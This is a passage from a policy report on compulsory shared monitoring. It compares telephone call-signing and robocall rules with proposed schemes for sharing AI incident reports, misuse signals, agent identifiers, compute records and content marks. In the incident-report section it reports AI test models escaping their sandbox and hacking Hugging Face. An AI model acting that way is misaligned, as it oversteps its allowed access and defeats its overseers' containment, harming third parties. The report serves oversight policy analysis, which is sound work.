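The FCC had already tried databases in the "white spaces", the television channels that no local station uses. In 2015 it cited the approval of several database companies there as a sign of emerging competition, but few devices followed. Large cities had few empty channels, the FCC later auctioned part of the television band, and manufacturers had little reason to make cheap equipment for a small market. CBRS offered a continuous block of 150 megahertz and could use the same 4G and 5G technology as ordinary mobile networks, so buyers did not have to wait for a new industry to form. At 6 GHz, where Wi-Fi is the main new use, a coordinator assigns frequencies and power to outdoor and higher-power equipment, but low-power indoor routers don't need one. Wi-Fi could therefore spread through the band before many people used coordination, so sales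 of 6 GHz routers are a poor measure of demand for coordination. The FCC's *Unlicensed Use of the 6 GHz Band* proposed in 2026 that coordinators be allowed to account for the signal that a building's walls absorb, which would let some indoor equipment transmit at higher power and give its owners more reason to connect.

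## How do telephone rules cut off carriers that do not join the common scheme?

An indoor Wi-Fi router works without a coordinator, but a telephone company has almost nothing to sell without interconnection, the arrangements under which networks pass calls to each other. The United States had 471 million retail telephone connections in June 2024, according to the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026). If a new carrier had 10,000 customers and no other company would take its calls, each customer could call only the other 9,999.

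This dependence makes the refusal duty powerful. The FCC has used the threat of exclusion to bring carriers into a common system for signing calls. The threat has been fairly effective at getting them to join, but there is much less evidence that it has reduced illegal calls.

### How a carrier signs a call

A caller using internet telephone software can display almost any number as the caller ID. Displaying a number other than one's own is called spoofing. It is sometimes legitimate, as when a business shows its main number on calls from every desk, but fraudsters also use it to pose as banks and tax offices. STIR/SHAKEN is a set of technical standards that lets the caller's carrier vouch for the number in a way that the receiving carrier can check.

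1. The carrier applies to the system's administrator for a token, which is proof that it may take part. It needs a revenue form on file with the FCC, a company number, and an entry in the Robocall Mitigation Database.
2. It shows the token to one of 11 approved certification authorities, which issues it a digital certificate. Certificates expire, so the carrier has to keep returning with a valid token.
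3. When a customer makes a call, the carrier writes a short record containing its own name, the calling number, and a grade for how much it knows about the caller. It signs the record with a secret key and attaches it to the message that sets up the call.
4. Any carriers in between pass the record along.
5. The receiving carrier uses a matching public key to verify the signature. If the check succeeds, it knows which carrier signed the call and that nobody has altered the number on the way.

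The grade, called an attestation, has three levels.

| Level | Did the signing carrier put the call onto the network? | Does it know its customer? | Has it verified the customer's right to the number? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (full) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B (partial) | Yes | Yes | No |
| C (gateway) | Usually not | No | No |

A typical C-level call comes from abroad, and the American carrier that first receives it has no relationship with the caller. Receiving carriers feed the grades into software that determines whether to block a call or label it as spam. The signatures also speed up traceback, in which an industry group follows a suspicious call to its source one carrier at a time.

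A call with a valid signature can still be fraudulent. A fraudster who rents a real number can properly get an A attestation, and an A from a careless carrier may mean nothing. Signed provenance data for pictures and video has the same limitation.

Signing is mostly a public good, since the caller's carrier does the work while the people it protects are often customers of other companies. The designers expected carriers to earn a reputation for honest signing, which would get their calls better treatment at the receiving end. But each carrier grades its own customers and earns money from their calls. Numeracle, which verifies callers' identities, told the FCC that this was a fundamental conflict of interest.

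### The law and the industry body

The telephone industry set up the system in 2018. Congress made it compulsory the following year in the TRACED Act, which told the FCC to require carriers to sign calls on internet-based networks by 30 June 2021. According to the FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Performs Required Evaluation of STIR/SHAKEN Implementation Extensions* (2025), carriers with no more than 100,000 lines at first had until June 2023. The FCC then shortened the extension by a year for small carriers without their own networks, because it found that these exempted carriers were likely to be a source of illegal robocalls.

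A few hardship exemptions remain. In late 2025, the FCC found 105 filings from companies that said they couldn't obtain a token, about 1 per cent of those in the database, and many didn't fully explain why. Two other exemptions matter more. Congress exempted the older parts of the network that cannot carry signatures, and the FCC exempts resellers that don't control the equipment needed to sign.

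An industry body, the Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority (STI-GA), decides who may sign calls. Its board represents different kinds of carriers, and it chooses the private company that issues the tokens. For 2026, the STI-GA charged small carriers $450 and the largest $97,500. When the FCC first made signing compulsory, it chose not to oversee the STI-GA, saying it did not yet know what problems might arise.

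Membership grew quickly after a 2024 FCC order required carriers to sign calls with their own certificates. Previously, they could use another company's. The STI-GA added little more than 100 carriers in 2024 and over 550 in 2025, bringing the total to more than 1,900. Most of the new members joined between June and September 2025. A long government shutdown later that year froze applications because the administrator has to check them against FCC databases that were unavailable or out of date.

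The STI-GA has enforced its fees much more strictly than its rules on honest signing. In 2025 the administrator revoked 99 tokens for unpaid fees and another 99 for missing revenue data, and later restored 60 of these. By May 2026 the STI-GA had told the FCC that it had never permanently revoked a token on its own initiative for any other reason. It had revoked some after FCC enforcement action, and some carriers had corrected their signing after complaints. To the FCC's knowledge, the STI-GA had never suspended or removed a certification authority.

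The FCC thought the STI-GA might be too forgiving and rely too much on formal complaints. Expelling a carrier for false grades is harder than expelling one for an unpaid bill, because it requires evidence about the carrier's customers. Members may be reluctant to judge each other, especially when the punishment could ruin a competitor.

### Removing 1,388 companies

The Robocall Mitigation Database had filings from 10,872 providers in April 2026, more than five times the number authorised to sign calls at the end of 2025. A company in the database must certify that it signs calls wherever its network allows, or explain which exemption applies. It must also describe how it prevents illegal calls and vets the companies that send it traffic. The refusal duty therefore gives the FCC power over companies that never sign calls themselves.

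In January 2024 the FCC required more information from companies and gave them until 26 February to update their filings. More than 2,000 missed the deadline. According to TransNexus' *FCC removes over 1,200 more deficient RMDs* (2025), on 29 March the agency warned the companies it later removed. In December it ordered 2,411 companies to correct their filings or explain why they should stay in the database.

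The FCC (2025) made the first removals on 6 August 2025, taking 185 companies out of the database. According to a later FCC (2025) announcement, all of them had appeared in at least one traceback, as a source or entry point of suspicious calls or because they had failed to respond. On 25 August the FCC removed another 1,203. Every other carrier had two business days to stop accepting calls directly from them. By TransNexus' count, the two rounds removed about 13.7 per cent of the database's entries.

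Most of these companies had therefore had about a year and a half to correct their paperwork. Their business partners then had two days to cut them off. The short deadline makes it hard for an excluded company to move its traffic elsewhere, but it also leaves little time to catch a mistake. Roth Jackson's *FCC's Enforcement Bureau Removes An Additional 1,203 Non-Compliant Voice Service Providers* (2025) says that some companies were apparently on the list in error. The law firm doesn't say how many, and it advises telecoms companies, so it has an interest in clients worrying about their filings. Still, a company needs the consent of two FCC bureaus to refile, which Roth Jackson calls a long and laborious process, whereas Britain's suspended gambling operators were back in business within about a week.

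An error also affects the carrier's customers, whose calls may no longer go through. The FCC's blocking rules protect emergency calls in nearly all circumstances, but they don't protect a shop's calls to its suppliers. A duty on cloud hosts to refuse service could similarly disrupt customers who had done nothing wrong.

The removals probably reduced illegal calls by less than you would expect from their number. The FCC removed the 1,203 companies because their filings were incomplete. *FCC Enforcement Action Removes Over 1,200 Providers from Robocall Mitigation Database* (2025) explains that the FCC also said they had carried suspected illegal calls, but this was not the legal basis for removing them. When the STI-GA compared its membership with the companies at risk of removal, it found only 52 possible matches. Most of the others had presumably never signed calls, and some may have carried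 little traffic.

Only seven companies lost their tokens after losing their database entries. Of the rest, some had a second entry under the name of an owner or affiliate, and others quickly refiled with the FCC's help. The STI-GA says it moved cautiously to avoid revoking tokens wrongly. That is reasonable because telecoms companies often merge, but a fraudulent carrier can also set up an affiliate. TransNexus' percentage implies that the database had about 10,100 entries before the August removals, so it was larger by the following April than it had been before them. Many of the additional entries may belong to honest new companies, but the regulator has to be able to tell these apart from expelled companies using new names.

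The FCC has also begun to use removal from the database for other purposes. In December 2025 it asked three Chinese telecoms companies to explain why keeping them in the database was not contrary to the public interest. According to *FCC First* (2025), this was the first time the agency had cited national security as a reason for removal. That month, the FCC (2025) also required internet telephone companies to make robocall and national security certifications to get direct access to new telephone numbers. A regulator that can cut companies off from the market may be tempted to use that power against problems the shared system was not built to solve.

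### Signatures and scams

Among the seven largest US carriers, about 85 per cent of the traffic between companies carried signatures in the first half of 2026, according to TNS (2026), which sells call-analysis services. For other carriers, the share was around 20 per cent. There has been little progress since 2023, when TNS also found that 85 per cent of traffic between large carriers was signed (GSMA, *TNS 2024 Robocall Investigation Report*, 2024). Only 17 per cent of calls from large carriers to smaller ones arrived signed that year, though this may not be directly comparable with the 2026 figure.

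Many calls lose their signatures before they reach the receiving carrier. TransNexus, which sells call-signing software, measures the share of calls that still have one when they arrive. That share rose from 44.4 per cent in *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025* to a record 54.8 per cent in *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026). More carriers supplied data for the second report (hundreds, up from well over a hundred), so part of the increase may come from the change in the sample.

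Calls arrive unsigned mainly because of old equipment. Internet-based networks can carry a signature in their call messages, but many older networks cannot. If a call crosses even one older segment, it loses its signature, and the receiving carrier can't tell who first signed it. A carrier can therefore follow every rule and still deliver unsigned calls because of another company's network along the route. TransNexus suspects that some carriers route calls through older networks on purpose to hide their identity. Cloud Communications Alliance's *Non-IP Networks and STIR/SHAKEN* describes a 2025 FCC proposal that would give older networks two years to upgrade or adopt another way of authenticating calls.

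The grades are somewhat useful for identifying robocalls. In August 2026, TransNexus classified 1.6 per cent of A-level calls as robocalls, compared with 3.8 per cent at B level and 7.8 per cent at C level. But the ten carriers with the highest proportion of robocalls still gave an A to 71 per cent of the calls they signed.

Estimates of how many bad calls receive an A vary widely. TNS estimates that 17 per cent of confirmed spoofed calls do, while Numeracle told the FCC that 48 per cent of illegal calls do. The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that illegally displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and found that more than half had an A or a B. These figures measure different things, and all three organisations want something from the FCC or from customers. But even by the lowest estimate, a receiving carrier cannot safely treat an A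 as proof that the number is genuine.

In one notorious case, Lingo Telecom gave A-level attestations to 3,978 robocalls that used spoofed numbers and an AI-generated imitation of President Joe Biden's voice. Lingo had relied on its customer's general assurance that it would use only numbers it was entitled to use. The signatures passed verification at the receiving end even though the caller had no right to use the numbers.

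It is harder to establish whether the system has reduced illegal calls. *FCC Releases Annual Robocall Report* (In Compliance Magazine) reports that consumers made 906,622 informal complaints to the FCC between 2020 and 2024, which it describes as a significant decrease. That is encouraging, but over those years carriers were also blocking more calls, prosecutors were pursuing the companies behind illegal calls, and some people may have stopped complaining. A five-year total also can't show whether complaints fell after carriers began signing calls.

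The FCC's first official evaluation, in 2022, looked only at whether the technology could authenticate caller ID, according to Mondaq's *Telephone and Texting Compliance News* (2025). The agency concluded that the framework worked as designed but that its benefits depended on carriers applying the standards properly (FCC, 2024). Before its second evaluation, it asked whether it should also measure the effect on illegal calls. In the second report, published in 2025, the FCC acknowledged that improper attestations were a problem and said that trust in the system could break down when carriers failed to sign calls, accepted unsigned ones or didn't check signatures. Trusty (2026), in *Statement of Commissioner Olivia Trusty*, described the results after roughly five years as "uneven".

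### Making carriers check their neighbours

Most illegal calls seem to come through a small number of companies. ZipDX, a telephone conferencing company that campaigns against robocalls, found that 25 carriers accounted for 80 per cent of the illegal calls it analysed, and 45 for 90 per cent. Removing those 45 could do more good than removing a thousand companies with incomplete filings. But other carriers often know which companies carry illegal calls and keep accepting their traffic. The National Consumer Law Center gave the example of SK Teleco, whose scam calls other companies kept accepting after repeated tracebacks.

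In May 2026 the FCC proposed to strengthen the refusal duty. Carriers already have to take reasonable steps to ensure that the companies sending them calls aren't sending a high volume of illegal ones. The proposed rule would require effective measures against all illegal calls. A carrier would have to collect information about each company, verify it, review the company's compliance record, monitor its traffic, and act on what it finds. It would have to make these checks before signing or renewing a contract, and whenever new evidence emerged.

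The proposal would also make it much harder to stay outside the signing system. Carriers would have to refuse unsigned calls that arrive over internet-based connections, so the duty to refuse would cover individual calls as well as companies. They could no longer give an A based on a general promise like the one Lingo accepted, or sell better grades to customers who bought another product. The STI-GA would have to vet applicants, look for evidence of misuse, and report to the FCC every quarter.

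Checking business partners is more practical than checking every customer, because each carrier takes calls directly from only a small fraction of the companies in the database. The checks could still be expensive for a small carrier. The duty to check also gives companies an excuse to cut off a competitor, much as the gas utilities did in *Radiant Burners*. The FCC recognised this risk and asked whether carriers should be liable if they used the checks for anticompetitive purposes. Under the existing rules, a carrier that loses its token can appeal to the FCC, although none has.

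Updating the technical standard is another difficulty. Each carrier has to meet the version in force at its own deadline, so the first group has to meet the standards of March 2020. The FCC asked whether to require the latest version instead. Carriers can at least update their software centrally, whereas a carmaker would have to update millions of eCall devices already on the road.

### Wiretaps and Salt Typhoon

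The May 2026 proposal would require carriers to collect bank details and copies of owners' identity documents. The FCC said it did not want to create new risks by requiring carriers to collect sensitive data without safeguards. American carriers already knew from experience that a foreign government may seek such data.

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) requires carriers to build their networks so that investigators with a court order can intercept a customer's communications. The law made wiretapping possible as telephone networks became digital. It also required every carrier to maintain a means of access useful to the police and potentially to spies. A foreign intelligence service that could see surveillance requests might learn which of its agents the Americans were watching.

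In a joint statement on 13 November 2024, the FBI and CISA (2024), the US cybersecurity agency, said that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into several telecoms companies in a "broad and significant cyber espionage campaign". The hackers, whom the press called Salt Typhoon, had stolen customers' call records and compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. They had also copied some information that law enforcement had requested under court orders.

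The Wall Street Journal had reported that the group may have gained access to the systems carriers used to answer wiretap orders, according to TechTarget. The joint statement confirmed that the hackers copied the information but did not identify the systems they took it from. The official account also does not establish that CALEA let the hackers in. Carriers keep call records for their own purposes and would receive court orders even without the 1994 law. But the case shows that intruders will look for surveillance data once they are inside a network, so a mandate that creates more of it can make a break-in more damaging.

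The government first responded with guidance on securing communications networks, which CISA (2024) and its partners in the United States, Australia, Canada and New Zealand published in December 2024. The FCC went further in January 2025, ruling that CALEA itself required carriers to protect their networks against unlawful access and interception, and proposing detailed security rules. Carriers that neglected certain basic precautions could have been in breach of the law, as TLP's *FCC Releases Adopted Order on Reconsideration Rescinding the CALEA Declaratory Ruling* (2025) explains.

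The FCC revoked the ruling by a 2–1 vote on 20 November 2025, after a change of administration, and withdrew the proposed rules. The FCC (2025) said that the ruling had misread the law and that carriers had shown they had strengthened their security since the attacks. In USTelecom's *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA* (2025), three industry associations welcomed the decision, arguing that companies needed agility to deal with changing threats. Gomez (2025) answered in *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* that the attack had shown how little incentive companies had to fix the weaknesses that made it possible.

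Carriers still have to build in access for wiretaps, but the broader security duty that the FCC attached to this requirement lasted only ten months. The FCC may have been right about the law, and detailed security rules can go out of date. A government that required AI developers to share a monitoring system could avoid a similar split by putting the security requirements in the same licence condition as the duty to connect. It could also limit what the system stores, as the FCC did in CBRS to keep the Navy's movements secret.

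## What monitoring systems could frontier AI developers be required to share?

Frontier AI developers could share incident reports, signals about customers who misuse models, identifiers for AI agents, and computing providers' logs of large training runs. Sharing misuse signals would benefit most from every developer taking part, but it would also expose the most about ordinary users. Incident reporting could start even if some developers did not take part.

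| System | What moves | From whom to whom | Does it depend on rivals joining? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Accounts of failures and near misses | Developer to a government office or neutral body, and ideally on to other developers | Partly, because one firm's reports are useful but patterns need several |
| Misuse signals | Details of a suspicious account or a method of attack | Developer to developer | Heavily |
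| Agent identifiers | A signed identifier and a way to reach the operator | Agent to the website or bank it deals with | Heavily, once sites want to refuse unidentified agents |
| Computing records | A customer's identity and the amount of computing used | Data centre operator to government | Partly, because totals need every operator the customer uses |

### Incident reports

In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their sandbox (a closed test environment), reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days later. A shared reporting channel might have revealed sooner that three companies had the same problem.

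California's SB 53 already requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. The reports are exempt from public-records law, and the office sends the governor and legislature an anonymised summary each year. The Cal OES page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to a confidential portal that members of the public can also use.

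But California said the Hugging Face hack did not meet the reporting threshold in its AI safety law (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under the law, losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The public learned of the hack because OpenAI chose to disclose it.

OpenAI has since asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. Its proposed definition covers conduct that could bypass another party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. This would probably have covered the July hack, but not a model that left its sandbox without touching anyone else's systems. *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026) reports that the governor ordered state agencies in September to develop safety regulations.

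A lower threshold has drawbacks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that broad definitions can make serious reports hard to find among trivial ones, and that vague definitions lead companies to report different things. It prefers voluntary channels for near misses. The Forum's members would have to file the compulsory reports, so they have an interest in a narrow definition. Still, they are probably right that near misses need separate treatment, because a company that fears a penalty will disclose as little as it can.

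Aviation has a well-tested system for reporting mistakes. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own to NASA, which doesn't regulate them and removes names before sharing the reports. The FAA generally won't penalise a pilot for an unintentional violation that the pilot reports within ten days, though this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. A neutral body could take reports from AI developers and their employees on similar terms. Anonymity would be harder to achieve because there are only a handful of frontier developers, compared with hundreds of thousands of American pilots, and the description of a failure might identify the company. Protection from penalties would therefore matter more than removing names.

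Without a legal duty, few companies report incidents. A Stanford group found that only three of 13 AI companies regularly produced incident reports (CalMatters, 2025). Public collections such as the AI Incident Database rely largely on press coverage, so they contain little about failures inside laboratories. In 2025 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, published a voluntary common reporting format with 29 criteria. Three states have now passed frontier AI laws that include incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Enforcement may be weak, however. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that California's SB 53 provides no systematic way to check compliance.

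California's system has the same gap as UN Regulation 155 does for cars. Under the text of the law on CounselStack, the state must review developers' reports and may pass them to other parts of government, but nobody is required to warn rival developers.

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes a government clearinghouse that would send each report to a group of specialists in, for example, cyberattacks or biological weapons. Reports would follow a common format covering where the developer had deployed the model, the evidence of what it could do, and the state of its security. To help rank them, Mehta multiplies three numbers:

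risk score = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach are each measured from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely deployed models in the industry. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁶ operations, and the model's autonomy is 0.8. In a small internal trial, where its reach is 0.01, the model scores 8 × 10²³. If the developer then connects it to products that raise its reach to 0.5, the score rises fiftyfold.

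The July hack exposes a weakness in this formula. A model in a sandbox has almost no reach, so a report about it would get very low priority until the model escaped. Mehta anticipates this by setting a minimum reach for the most capable models, but does not say how high it should be. Mehta suggests starting with a voluntary pilot because the two American agencies in the proposal, one responsible for export controls and the other for testing AI, cannot require anyone to report incidents.

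### Recognising someone a rival has banned

A developer that closes an account usually protects only its own service. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The report is meant partly to help other developers recognise similar behaviour. OpenAI has published similar reports since at least February 2024. But these reports can appear months after the event, and because they are public, they can hardly include the payment details that would let another company spot the same person.

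The Frontier Model Forum gives its members a private way to exchange information, under an agreement they signed in March 2025. By May 2026, the members were Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three permitted subjects: weaknesses in models and their safeguards, threats such as possible attackers, and dangerous capabilities. A recipient may use the information only for nine listed purposes, all related to safety or security.

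The Frontier Model Forum reports in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* that its members have shared collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, and information about security flaws. The Forum says this sharing has improved members' security but gives no figures. Members may also share information about attackers, but the Forum does not describe a common list of banned customers.

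Information sharing between developers has gone furthest on distillation, where their own commercial interests are at stake. OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet announced in April 2026 that they would share information about Chinese-linked attempts to extract their models' abilities, according to FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026). In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) reported that these campaigns spread their activity over several providers, and recommended comparing records across them. The agencies named Grok among the targets, but its developer was not one of the Forum's six members, so any information the six pooled would have left out the activity against Grok. The Forum plans to try sharing information with other frontier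 companies.

Government channels mostly deal with software flaws rather than customers. CISA (2025) published a voluntary process for sharing AI-related cyber incidents and vulnerabilities. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reported in February that a planned federal centre for AI security information was still under discussion and had no completion date. The White House announced in July that AI developers and providers of essential services would share vulnerabilities found by advanced models, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026).

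### One actor, three providers

Suppose three providers each give points to suspicious requests and examine any account that collects 10 points in a month. One person works on the same harmful project through all three in the same month, collecting 6 points at the first, 5 at the second and 7 at the third, so no provider examines the person's account. The combined total is 18 points. The threshold for pooled points should be higher than 10, because many honest people also use several providers, but 18 would exceed even a threshold of 15.

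To add up the points, the providers have to work out that the three accounts belong to one person. They could compare payment cards or phone numbers, but families share cards, and phone companies reissue old numbers. If providers compare 100 million users with a list of 1,000 banned people, they make 100 billion comparisons. Even a matching rule that wrongly links two strangers only once in a billion comparisons would produce about 100 false matches.

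Real campaigns can be much larger than this example. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges to about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of roughly 670 per account, which a busy programmer could easily match. Similarities between accounts were probably more revealing than the volume of traffic from any single account.

False alarms are a bigger problem when misuse is rare. Suppose that 1,000 of the 100 million users are planning serious harm, and that the pooled system detects 90 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 0.1 per cent of everyone else. In a month, it correctly flags 900 people and wrongly flags about 100,000, so fewer than one alert in a hundred is correct. If each alert takes half an hour to review, the providers need more than 330 full-time reviewers.

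A second check can help considerably. If it clears 99 per cent of the innocent people flagged by the first and still flags 90 per cent of the guilty ones, 810 correct alerts remain alongside about 1,000 false ones. This assumes that the second check doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes, but a biosecurity researcher whose legitimate questions set off the first detector might well set off the second.

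| Case (100 million users) | Actual offenders | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare misuse, one check | 1,000 | 900 | 99,999 | 0.9% |
| Rare misuse, two checks | 1,000 | 810 | 1,000 | 45% |
| Common misuse, one check | 24,000 | 21,600 | 99,976 | 18% |

The last row uses the number of accounts in Anthropic's case, as if each had a different owner. The detector is the same, but its alerts are about 20 times more likely to be correct because there are more offenders to find. Shared monitoring is therefore likely to work better against mass extraction or fraud than against the rare would-be weapon maker, who may be the main reason for a mandate.

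With error rates like these, an alert from one provider should lead another to review the account, not close it automatically. Technology companies already do something similar through Lantern, which an industry association launched in 2023, to share signals such as email addresses linked to child sexual exploitation. Each company treats a signal as a clue and investigates under its own rules.

A monitoring mistake can be serious even when only one company acts on it. In 2021 Google closed the account of a father who had photographed his young son's infection for a doctor, and it did not restore the account after the police cleared him. If other companies had copied that decision, he might have lost several services at once. Someone wrongly listed by one AI developer needs a way to correct the record with all of them, much as a phone company removed from the robocall database needs a way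 to be reinstated.

### How a bank would check an AI agent

An AI agent is a system that takes actions, such as booking a flight or moving money, often without a person watching. A bank that receives an instruction from an agent may not know who runs the agent or whom to call if it malfunctions. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes giving each running instance of a system, such as a single chat session, an identifier that the other party could use to look up information about it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) treats identifiers as part of a wider set of shared protocols, including ways to report incidents and reverse an agent's actions.

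A check by a bank could work as follows.

1. The company that runs the agent lists a public key in a directory and keeps the matching secret key.
2. The agent asks to pay €200 from a customer's account. Its message carries an identifier and a signature made with the secret key.
3. The bank checks the signature against the public key and makes sure that the company has not cancelled the identifier.
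4. The bank checks that the customer has allowed this agent to make payments of that size.
5. The bank stores the identifier with the payment. If the customer complains, the bank sends it to the company, which finds the record of what the agent did.

Each payment has to include only the identifier and the customer's permission. The company keeps the activity record, which might include private emails the agent read, and shares it only when someone has a good reason to ask for it. As with telephone calls, a valid signature proves who vouches for the agent but doesn't prove that the agent is behaving well.

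The signing technology is mature. In 2025 OpenAI began signing the web requests of its ChatGPT agent, and Visa and Mastercard announced ways for shops to recognise agents that buy things. The harder problems are getting banks, shops and rival developers to accept the same directory and deciding who may remove a company from it. If the largest developers ran the directory, they could keep out a smaller competitor.

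A bank benefits as soon as one developer joins, because it can at least contact that developer. But it can't sensibly refuse unidentified agents until most honest agents have identifiers. A mandate could get the industry to that point, and requiring banks to refuse unidentified agents could then bring in the remaining developers. Identifiers also create a new way to track people, since shops could combine their records on an agent that used the same identifier everywhere. The company issuing the identifiers could avoid this by using a different one for each site.

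### What computing providers could record

Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that the data centre's operator can hardly fail to notice. For example, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy 25,000 chips for about 116 days if each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The operator could record the customer's identity, the number of chips and the dates without reading any of the customer's data.

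*Response to OSTP “National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Request for Information”* (Fist, Depp and Withers, 2023) recommended that the US government track data centres able to train frontier models efficiently. Operators would have to meet minimum security standards and check the identity of customers who used large amounts of computing power, much as banks do with new clients.

In October 2023 President Biden adopted part of this approach by ordering developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. The Commerce Department then proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report those training large models. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Cloud companies still need much of the same information for billing, so a new rule would mainly have to set a common format and specify who receives the records.

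One data centre operator's records can help an investigator even if no other operator keeps any. But when a customer rents from several operators, their records have to be combined to show how much it rented in total. Some developers own their data centres and would be keeping records about themselves. An outside auditor could check those records against chip purchases and electricity use.

The amount of computing used to train a model is only a rough guide to its danger. As Fist and colleagues acknowledged, better training methods reduce the computing power needed to reach a dangerous capability, so a fixed threshold catches fewer dangerous models over time. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended that policymakers be able to replace the measure as well as update the threshold. Operators might also mistake ordinary use for training,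 since answering millions of chatbot users can take as much computing as a training run. Computing records are therefore most useful for finding developers that should have reported a model and didn't.

### Keeping the logs apart

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, legal troubles and business plans. A central store of these conversations would attract criminals and foreign intelligence services, as the wiretap information in telephone networks apparently did. A government might also search the store for weapon makers at first and later for its critics. Even if usage records contained no names, rivals could learn from them which customers a developer had won.

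Data minimisation, which means collecting and sharing only what the task requires, addresses much of this risk. A developer could send its rivals a scrambled account identifier, a short code for the suspected misuse and an expiry date for the entry, without sharing the conversation itself. This needs no new technology, but the recipient could not judge from the code whether the original suspicion was reasonable, so it would have to check its own customer's activity before acting.

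Local matching means that each provider searches its own records instead of sending them to a central store. Scrambling phone numbers is not enough to protect them, because there are so few possible numbers that someone could scramble them all and compare the results. Private set intersection lets two companies find the entries their lists have in common without revealing the rest. Companies already use related methods to check customers' passwords against lists of stolen ones.

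Finding exact matches privately is the easy case. In the three-provider example, the companies would also have to add up their scores without showing them to each other. Cryptographic methods can do this too, and employers in Boston have used one to compare men's and women's pay without disclosing their payrolls. It is much harder to detect privately that two differently worded requests belong to the same harmful project, and these methods are not yet ready for a mandate that depends on it.

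One organisation could hold the scores and another the key linking them to people, and both would have to agree before anyone learned a name. This would make a single break-in or abusive official much less dangerous. The cryptography is well established, but the institutions would be new and might be too slow in an emergency. A licence condition could allow faster access for imminent threats to life and require an outside body to review each use afterwards.

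None of these protections would correct a flawed detector that every developer had copied. Suppose three developers each build a detector that misses 10 per cent of serious cases. If their mistakes were independent, all three would miss the same case once in a thousand, compared with once in ten if they used a common detector. Real detectors would probably miss some of the same cases because developers use similar data and methods, so the benefit of separate detectors would be smaller. Even so, a mandate should standardise the signals that developers exchange and let each developer build its own detector.

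## Could AI developers be required to share a system for marking content?

Developers can each build their own misuse detector, but a marking system needs at least a common format, because nobody can read a hidden mark in a picture without knowing how the developer put it there. The system works better if the detector is shared too. Governments have begun to require parts of such a system. Since September 2025, Chinese app stores have had to check an AI app's labelling before listing it. From January 2027, California will forbid websites from knowingly offering downloadable AI models that don't mark their output. Both rules control access to a market, but the Chinese check seems to consist mostly of paperwork, and the hidden label that China requires is easily lost in ordinary handling.

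### Signatures, watermarks and records

The best-known format for provenance data comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and other organisations set up. Its Content Credentials are a form of metadata, information stored in a file alongside the picture or sound. A credential can list the tool that made the content, the time, and any later edits. It also contains a hash, a short code calculated from the content. The developer signs the credential much as a carrier signs a call. If someone alters the picture afterwards, the hash no longer matches it.

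Signed content can still be misleading, as signed calls can. In September 2025 Nikon suspended its signing service after a user showed that one of its cameras could sign a picture it had not taken.

A watermark is a pattern in the content itself. The developer slightly adjusts the pixels, sound or choice of words in a way that people don't notice but a detector can find. A watermark can survive when a file loses its metadata, but it holds much less information than metadata does, and a detector can give only the probability that the watermark is present.

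The developer can also store a fingerprint of each picture its system produces and check later pictures against this record. A fingerprint is a compact description that stays nearly the same if someone resizes the file. This method doesn't depend on a mark in the file that could be lost. But the developer has to store billions of fingerprints, which amount to a log of what its customers have made.

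Some detectors don't need a mark because they look for patterns typical of AI output. Li (2026), in *AI-Generated Content Authentication Requires Cross-Border, Cross-Platform Cooperation on Content Labelling*, notes that regulators mostly rely on metadata and watermarks together.

### From the generator to the news feed

Suppose someone asks an image generator for a picture of a flooded railway station and posts it as news.

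1. The generator makes the picture and embeds a watermark in the pixels.
2. The developer's server attaches a signed credential naming the generator and the time. It may also store a fingerprint.
3. The user uploads the file to a social network, which makes smaller copies for phones. Unless the network's software carries the credential over, the copies have none. Even if it does, the hash no longer matches the resized picture, so the network has to add a signed entry of its own to record the change.
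4. A suspicious viewer checks the picture. A credential reader finds nothing. The watermark may still be there, but the viewer has to guess which developer's detector to try.

The credential disappears in the third step, where neither the developer nor the viewer can prevent it. As a partial remedy, the C2PA standard allows the watermark to contain an identifier that leads to a stored copy of the credential. For this to work, someone has to keep the copies for years, and every reader has to know where to look. A common registry could store the copies and give every reader the same place to look.

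### Counting favoured words

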